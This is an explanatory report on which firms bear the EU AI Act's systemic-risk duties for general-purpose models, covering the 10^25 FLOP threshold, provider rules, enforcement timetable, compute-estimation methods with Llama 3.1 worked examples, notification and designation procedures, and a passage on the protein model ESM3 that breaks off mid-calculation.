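# Which firms bear the EU AI Act's systemic-risk obligations under the compute threshold

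## The AI Act's two levels of duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants or a chatbot on a bank's website. One chapter concerns the models on which such products are built. The original plan covered only applications, and EU policymakers added the models after the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

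The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has two levels of duties. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must meet a basic set, mostly documentation. A company whose model carries "systemic risk" has additional, heavier duties. The law presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the model, and in practice this threshold settles most cases. Which firms bear the heavier duties therefore depends mostly on whose model it is and how much computation went into it.

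### General-purpose models and the size of 10^25

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

Engineers cannot measure "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so they affect most firms much as binding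 rules would.

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations. The developer runs examples through the model, measures how wrong its output is, and slightly adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine what it produces) each time. Here, FLOP refers to the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

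The 10^25 threshold is ten trillion trillion operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip of the last few years, would take about 317 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would take just under twelve days if they ran at peak speed throughout. Real runs take longer because chips never sustain that speed. The lower threshold of 10^23 is a hundred times smaller, so the same ten thousand chips would reach it in under three hours at peak speed.

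The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute, and the Act's preamble mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality. A model's capabilities can override this threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or play chess, while a broadly capable model is general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. These exceptions don't help a firm with a large chatbot model, which will be far past 10^23 FLOP and obviously general.

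### Who counts as a provider, inside Europe and outside it

The duties fall on the model's provider. This is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission reads this broadly to include offering the model through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model), posting the weights for download, or putting the model inside a website or phone app. Even in-house use can count if the model runs processes essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU.

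Some of the Commission's examples show which firm is responsible when several are involved. A company that pays another to build a model and then releases it under its own name is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's owner. A firm that fine-tunes or otherwise changes another provider's model, called a downstream modifier, becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

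Article 2 applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether they are established or located within the Union". European product law generally holds foreign manufacturers to the same standard as local ones. The only difference for a provider outside the EU is that it must normally appoint an authorised representative in the Union before releasing the model.

A developer that supplies its model through another company can still bear these duties. If an American developer supplies a model to a Korean company, which builds it into an app and launches the app in Germany, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market at that point. It treats the American developer as the model's provider unless the developer had excluded EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the Korean company becomes the provider.

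A firm can avoid these rules by staying out of the EU market. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) thought it unlikely that large multinational companies would give up that market permanently to escape them.

Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. National regulators enforce much of the rest of the Act. The AI Office is small compared with the companies it oversees. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36.

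### The basic duties and the added ones

Article 53 contains the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model:

- write technical documentation and keep it current, for the AI Office and national authorities to request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to do so;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

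The documentation includes the model's architecture, number of parameters and intended tasks. As Smith and colleagues point out, the AI Office can ask for more than a business customer can, including details of the training process and an estimate of energy use. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

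Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

The Act defines "systemic risk" narrowly, as a risk specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the EU market significantly, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale as other firms build on the model. The Commission's examples include risks to fundamental rights and the loss of human control over a model.

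artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, an online edition of that provision, sets out two ways for a model to enter the class. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The other is a Commission decision that a model is equivalent in capability or impact, taken on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it. The figure of 10^25 belongs to the first route, and it is only a presumption. A provider above it may try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that sits below it.

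The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models, and the European Commission expects that level to move as the field advances. But the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model trained with just over 10^25 floating-point operations could be near the frontier one year and well behind it two years later, and it would still initially be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

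### Why legislators used compute

Regulators want to know what a model can do, but that is hard to write into law for a technology that can do many different tasks. The Commission concluded that it could not draw up a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. The Act allows for benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, but the only number in Article 51 is for compute.

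Compute is a practical measure because it typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. Providers can estimate it easily, and they can do so before the model exists, when benchmarks cannot yet be run. According to recital 112 of the Act's preamble, in the edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu, training takes long planning and developers allocate their computing resources in advance. A firm can therefore tell the Commission that a model will exceed the threshold before it finishes training.

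Recital 111, also at artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that it is an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a strong model can end up below a fixed threshold. Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect, pushing fairly ordinary models above it. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary through delegated acts, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The European Commission's fact page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists the threshold as "currently under review".

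Legislators had very few models in view in 2023 and 2024. Smith and colleagues reported in August 2024 that, according to the Commission, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The European rule therefore covered more models, including at least one already on sale. Even so, Smith and colleagues noted that only a limited number of companies met the European threshold, many of them American. That was a fair description of 2024, but developers have trained many large models since.

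### The timetable, and whether the 2026 amendments changed it

The model duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them about how they assess and reduce risk. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

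A provider that had a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply for that model. The AI Office starts supervising such models only from that later date, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

| Model first placed on the EU market | Provider must comply | Commission can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
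| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | From release | From 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 or later | From release | From release |

For a systemic-risk model, some duties, notification among them, can start before release.

GPT-4, the model the Commission had named as an example, falls in the first row. The treatment of updates to older models is less clear, but the European Commission regards everything a provider does after the large pre-training run (the initial training on bulk data) as further development of the same model. On that reading, a firm that fine-tunes a model from early 2025 probably keeps the 2027 deadline, while a firm that starts a fresh pre-training run has a new model and no grace period. Frontier developers release new generations so often that the extra time is unlikely to cover their leading products for long.

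Soon after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

The EU postponed part of the AI Act in 2026 but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement date, and moved the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk systems are a separate category that covers sensitive uses and certain regulated products. The law did not change Articles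 51 to 55, the August 2025 start date for the model duties, or the August 2027 deadline for older models.

The omnibus made two related changes, neither of which affects which models count as carrying systemic risk. The Commission can no longer give formal legal approval to codes of practice for model providers, though providers may still rely on a code it has assessed as adequate. The AI Office also gained wider authority over AI systems when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for some sensitive sectors. A company that makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it will therefore usually answer to the AI Office for both.

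Critics argue that the AI Act's rules for frontier models hold back European AI. Bertuzzi reports a wider industry complaint that companies must spend money on lawyers that they would rather spend on engineers. Defenders reply that the heavier duties fall mainly on foreign firms, so European developers have little to lose from them.

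## How to count a model's training compute

To find out whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its developer must determine which operations count and then estimate their total. An annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines gives rules for both steps. Outsiders can repeat the calculation if the developer has published the inputs, but few developers publish all of them. Some common mistakes are large enough to put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

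### What goes into the count

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, training compute includes all the compute a developer uses to make the model more capable before releasing it. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of data) and synthetic data generation (using a model to write training examples). Because methods change quickly, the European Commission adopted a general rule instead of a complete list. Providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly updates its parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on how well it scores, therefore counts, although the recital doesn't list it.

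The compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the total if the public cannot access the data. This includes the compute for examples that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

The Commission lets providers leave out the compute they spend on:

- training a "parent" model from whose outputs the new model learns, a technique called distillation;
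- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluating the model or attacking it to find weaknesses;
- research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

This wide count applies to the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only operations that directly contribute to parameter updates.

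*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended a narrower count for the higher threshold too. It would count only operations that update the final model's parameters or produce training material that depends on the model's current state. Compute spent generating synthetic data that another developer could reuse would therefore not count, much as human-written text adds nothing to the total. The study acknowledged that Recital 111 supports a broader count, and the Commission's rule follows the recital.

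### When the estimate is due and how exact it must be

A provider should estimate the model's total training compute before it starts the large pre-training run. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks beforehand whether a model will exceed the threshold. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission expects the provider to keep monitoring its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

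Later training by the same provider counts towards the same model's total. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its provider used another 2.5 × 10^24 on updates. The Commission's instruction to monitor the whole lifecycle suggests that it would reject a provider's argument that the recital covers only work done before deployment.

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. The tolerance matters only near the 10^25 threshold. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true amount could be on either side of the threshold, even if the estimate meets the Commission's standard. The legal presumption depends on the actual amount, so a firm that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may still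 have a model above the threshold.

### Counting from the model's architecture

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of data:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of active parameters (those used for each token), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed in training. Each pass through the same data adds to D. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so D is about 10 trillion.

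The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Erben and colleagues explain that running the token through the model takes about two, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four.

Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published the inputs. It is a dense model, meaning that every parameter is active for every token. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gave its size as 405 billion parameters and its pre-training data as 15.6 trillion tokens:

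6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's figure for pre-training is the same. The formula leaves out one part of the computation, comparing each token with the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues included it and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula's result was about 6% too low. They also roughly estimated the supervised fine-tuning that followed at 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training.

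Turned round, the formula gives the amount of data that takes a model of a given size to the threshold.

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 20 billion | 83 trillion |
| 50 billion | 33 trillion |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion |
| 405 billion | 4.1 trillion |

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists 36 trillion training tokens for several small Qwen3 models. A model trained on that much data would need about 46 billion active parameters to reach the threshold.

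### Counting from the hardware

The second method starts from the chips:

**C = N × L × H × U**

N is the number of chips, and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

Meta's training-time table, as given in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. That is N times L, and it comes to 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. On a cluster of 16,384 chips, the number Erben and colleagues give for this model, it is equivalent to about 78 days. The chip's maker, NVIDIA, puts its peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, gives achieved speeds of between 380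 and 430 trillion, or 38% to 43% of the peak. With a middle value of 400 trillion, U is 0.404:

(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.404 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

As another check, NVIDIA's benchmarking notes list 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for training on one sequence of 8,192 tokens. Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens make about 1.9 billion such sequences.

| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Short formula, 6 × P × D | 3.8 × 10^25 |
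| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA's figure per sequence, multiplied by the number of sequences | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 |

The hardware result is 17% above the short formula's. The two would match if utilisation averaged about 35% over all the reported hours. The hours probably include some work after pre-training, and the chips may have run below their usual speed for part of the time. Chip failures explain little of the gap. They came about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures reduced utilisation by only around 1%. All four estimates are close to four times the threshold, so the choice of method does not affect this model's classification.

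For a model smaller than Llama, the choice of method could decide whether it crosses the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model that comes to 8.5 × 10^24 by one method might come to 1.2 × 10^25 by the other. They recommended that providers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which for Llama is 4.1 × 10^25. The Commission lets the provider choose a single method, and few firms would choose the one that puts them over the threshold. But providers must document their assumptions, which gives the AI Office something to check.

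### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many European firms adapt models that others trained. Under the one-third rule, such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute to modify it.

Suppose a European software company downloads Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of legal documents. The limit is a third of the original model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^25. The company's own training takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^10, or 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one five-hundredth of the limit. This would take about 17 hours on 1,000 H100 chips at the speed Meta achieved. To reach the limit, the company would have to train on 5.2 trillion tokens, which would take the same chips a year. Many fine-tuning methods that use less compute freeze most of the parameters. Each frozen parameter takes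 four operations per token instead of six, which lowers the count further.

The European Commission made the limit relative so that it would treat large and small models alike, because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is bigger. It acknowledged that few modifications currently reach a third, but it expects more to do so as firms put more compute into modification.

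If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute went into the original model, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 when it is not. A company training a model with 30 billion active parameters would reach the lower limit after about 185 billion tokens, a plausible amount for a project to teach a foreign model several European languages. A rough but defensible estimate of the original's compute could raise that limit. For example, if the company could establish that the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its limit would be 5 trillion.

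Above the limit, a modifier's duties depend on the original model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes and the new training data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier also takes on the Article 55 duties. A customer that fine-tunes a model through a foreign provider's API never holds the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, which suggests that the original provider often remains responsible.

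The one-third threshold is only an indicator, and much smaller modifications can still matter. Erben and colleagues looked at Tülu 405B, which the American institute AllenAI built on Llama. Training the model to prefer better answers, one step in the process, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the original model's compute. They warned that techniques that use this little compute can significantly strengthen particular capabilities, including some that bear on systemic risk. For now, though, a European company that adapts a foreign model will almost never take on the systemic-risk obligations, which stay with the foreign developer.

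### Mistakes that can move a model across the line

The biggest mistake is to use a model's total parameters in the formula instead of its active ones, which are those used to process each token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The Commission's annex defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, where the total and active counts are the same. Using the total count for a mixture-of-experts model gives a compute figure that is far too high.

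Trinity Large, one of the models in *UberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Using active parameters gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Mistakenly using total parameters gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well above it. This error inflates the estimate by a factor of 31, and no other error is likely to come close. It is also easy to make because developers usually advertise the total.

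Missing token counts cause smaller errors but are harder to correct. A developer that releases a model's weights reveals the model's size but may not disclose how much data it was trained on. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP with 14 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^25 with 20 trillion. Both token counts are ordinary for a large model, so an outsider who has to guess the count cannot tell whether this model reaches the 10^25 threshold. A model with 10 billion active parameters would need 167 trillion tokens to reach it, so an outsider can classify that model without knowing the exact count.

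Low-precision arithmetic can make a hardware estimate wrong by a factor of two. Chips work faster with shorter numbers. According to NVIDIA, the H100's peak rises from 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers to 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the estimate has to use the peak for the format the developer used in training. With the wrong peak, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to have used 1.2 × 10^25, or the reverse. The architecture method avoids this problem because it does not depend on the number format.

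Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to as little as 0.16 for networks with one-bit parameters, a figure they derive from energy use. A factor that low is hard to reconcile with a rule that ignores precision, and a provider that relied on it to stay below the threshold would be taking a risk.

Utilisation is often a guess. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, so two people who agree on the chips and the hours could reach estimates that differ threefold. The Commission assumed 50% in its worked examples. That assumption would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about 45% above the result from the short formula. Chip-hours can mislead too, since developers often publish one total for a whole family of models. Meta's total for the three Llama 3.1 models was 39.3 million hours, 27% more than the largest model alone used.

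Reinforcement learning makes both methods less reliable. The model first generates answers, at about two operations per active parameter for each token, and the developer then trains it on those answers at the usual six. Pre-training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model then generates 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and is trained on all of them, that adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.06 × 10^25. An outsider who counted only the pre-training data would put the model below the threshold.

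Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but if a language model searched as heavily for good answers, a formula that counts only training tokens would leave out nearly all of its compute.

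The hardware method does capture generation, but outsiders rarely know the chips' utilisation during that phase. A model writes its answers one token at a time, and the chips are often idle while they wait for data from memory. If the true utilisation were 10% and the estimate assumed 40%, the estimate would overstate the compute used in that phase by a factor of four. This hardly matters when reinforcement learning makes up 1% of the total. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training. At that share, leaving out the later training would misclassify any model whose pre-training alone used between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

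### Compute that stays outside the count

A developer can also follow the rules exactly and end up with a low figure for a capable model. Distillation offers the most room for this. Suppose a firm uses a parent model with 400 billion active parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, to train a smaller model. The parent's training does not count towards the smaller model's total. If the parent generates 10 billion tokens of private training data, that adds only 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The smaller model could stay well below the 10^25 threshold even though much of its ability came from a parent trained with five times that amount.

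However, the exclusion covers only the parent's training. Running the parent contributes to the new model's capabilities, so under the general rule that compute should count. The amount depends on how much the parent has to process, and it can be large when the parent supplies guidance on every token of the pre-training data, as some forms of distillation require. With the same 400-billion-parameter parent and 15 trillion tokens, running the parent would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to put the smaller model above the threshold even without counting its own training.

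Leaving out the parent's training has a practical justification, because a provider may be learning from another company's model and be unable to find out how much compute went into it. Erben and colleagues make the related point that nobody can reliably say what share of an auxiliary model's training compute contributes to the quality of the data it produces. But the exclusion also applies when the provider trained the parent itself and knows the exact figure. To cover a distilled model that matches the most advanced ones, the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate models below the threshold.

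Publishing synthetic data has a similar effect. The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because providers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. On a literal reading, a firm slightly above the threshold could publish its synthetic data and subtract the compute used to generate it. Competitors could then use the data too, which probably makes this option less attractive.

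If a developer merges the weights of separately trained models, or builds a new model from existing weights, the compute behind those weights counts towards the new model's total. Splitting the work across four models of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore doesn't avoid the threshold if the developer then combines them into one mixture-of-experts model, because the total is 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would have counted only the largest of the four, though they admit that developers could exploit this to hide compute. When the merged models share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once, which seems the natural reading of the Commission's rule too. Counting it twice could push a model over the threshold by mistake.

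A firm could instead keep four such models separate behind a single chatbot and send each question to the one best suited to it. Each model would have its own count of 3 × 10^24, and the annex contains no rule for adding them up. Erben and colleagues would not add them either, because such a combination typically shows no capabilities that its members lack.

If two independent firms split a model's training, the total can slightly exceed the compute threshold without any provider being responsible for it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The second company does not become a provider because it added only 22% of the original compute, and the first is not responsible for what an outsider did. If the first company had done the extra training itself, or paid a contractor to do it, the whole amount would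 have counted. A model can reach at most 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP this way.

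## What a firm above the threshold must do

A provider that estimates its model's training compute at more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, usually before training starts. The provider can argue that the model is an exception, but it must meet the systemic-risk obligations while it waits for an answer. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

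### Notifying the Commission

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must estimate compute before the large pre-training run, so it will normally know by then whether the model will meet the threshold. The Commission requires notification if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold, even if this isn't certain.

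The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the method used to estimate it, including any approximations. Providers file it through EU SEND, a secure document platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A foreign provider's authorised representative can file on its behalf.

Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, starting on 22 March and finishing 80 days later. It must notify the European Commission by 15 March, a week before training begins. If training runs at a steady pace, it passes 10^25 FLOP after 20 days, on 11 April. The model then enters the systemic-risk class and the added duties begin, with three quarters of the training still to come.

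On the Commission's reading, the only other event that triggers a notification is a downstream modifier exceeding the one-third limit when it changes a systemic-risk model. On a literal reading of Article 51, an efficient model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best in the world would also carry systemic risk, because the compute threshold creates a presumption and is not a requirement. Yet its provider would not have to notify the Commission, and when the Commission wrote its 2025 guidelines, it had not yet specified the benchmarks that would settle the question. In practice, the Commission would have to designate such a model.

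If a provider above the threshold fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The added duties then date back to when the model crossed the threshold, so the provider gains nothing by staying silent if the Commission finds out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two of the ways the Commission could find out: a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers and a separate reporting channel for companies that build on their models.

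### Arguing that a model is an exception

Along with its notification, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This argument most obviously fits a model that took a lot of compute to train but performs well below the leading models.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission expects benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, size, training data and access to tools. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A provider therefore has a better chance of rebutting the presumption for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 8 × 10^25 with the same benchmark scores.

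Because notification usually comes before training, the provider often has no results from the model to show. The Commission accepts forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. A company that relies on forecasts has to document that it expects its new model to be less capable than the most advanced models.

A provider can't avoid its Article 55 duties by arguing that its model has strong safeguards. The Commission's position is that such a model still poses systemic risks that someone must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can, however, use those safeguards to meet its duties.

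Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the added duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. If the company in the example won its case on 1 August, it would have spent almost four months under Article 55.

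Even after winning, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example because further training makes the model much stronger than forecast. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

A model that was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission in 2025 may be unremarkable by 2027, but Article 52 gives the provider no clear way to have it removed from the systemic-risk class. The provider can argue for an exception only with its notification, and it can request a reassessment only if the Commission designated the model on the basis of Annex XIII, the Act's list of designation criteria. The Commission could raise the threshold or agree to reassess the model, but the provider has no express right to either.

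### Designating a model below the threshold

To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission weighs the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The scientific panel that can alert it to such models has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting in 2026. The first three criteria below come from Prighter's *Annex XIII* and the others from the edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- the number of parameters;
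- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or indicators of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the types of input and output, and the state of the art for each type;
- benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Commission presumes that a model has high reach once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A mid-sized European developer could pass that number long before training a model with 10^25 FLOP, so it matters whether the Commission can designate a model based on reach alone.

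The AI Act can be read either way on whether wide use alone can make a model a systemic risk. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concern only the number of users. However, Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, and the Act's definition ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) conclude in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that Annex XIII remains bound to that definition. They regard this as a flaw in the law, because a widely used model can spread discrimination or false information without being among the most advanced.

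Under the current text, a provider that the Commission designated only because its model was popular would have a reasonable case against the designation in court. The Commission has been studying the question, and in October 2025 it released six outside reports on classifying models, including one on reach as a criterion and another on how to identify high-impact capabilities (European Commission, 2025).

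A provider designated on these criteria can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before making a new request.

| How the model enters the class | When the added duties begin | How the provider can contest it |
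|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25, provider notifies | When the model crosses the threshold | Arguments filed with the notification |
| Compute above 10^25, provider fails to notify | When the model crossed the threshold, even if the Commission learns of it later | No reassessment right in Article 52 |
| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Reassessment request after six months |

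A provider can also challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts.

### Could the Commission designate a biology model?

ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, is a useful test of how broadly designation applies because it is very different from a chatbot. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The models have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Researchers can download the smallest, but the other two are available only through an API with safety filters.

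*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, but argues that it should.

They are concerned about biological weapons. They divided an attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based these subjective ratings on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They also cite researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to real-world risk.

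Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission would have to decide that ESM3 is one before considering systemic risk. Several points support that classification: ESM3 performs several different protein tasks, other software can build on it, and the Act's preamble treats a billion parameters combined with large-scale training as a sign of generality. But the Commission's working test requires a model to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, and ESM3 does neither. The guidelines also exclude, as an example, a model built only to simulate weather or physical systems, and a protein model looks much closer to that than to a chatbot.

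The paper's compute figure raises another problem. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, ten times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. This is almost certainly too high. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that the paper lists, the short formula gives:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) = 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

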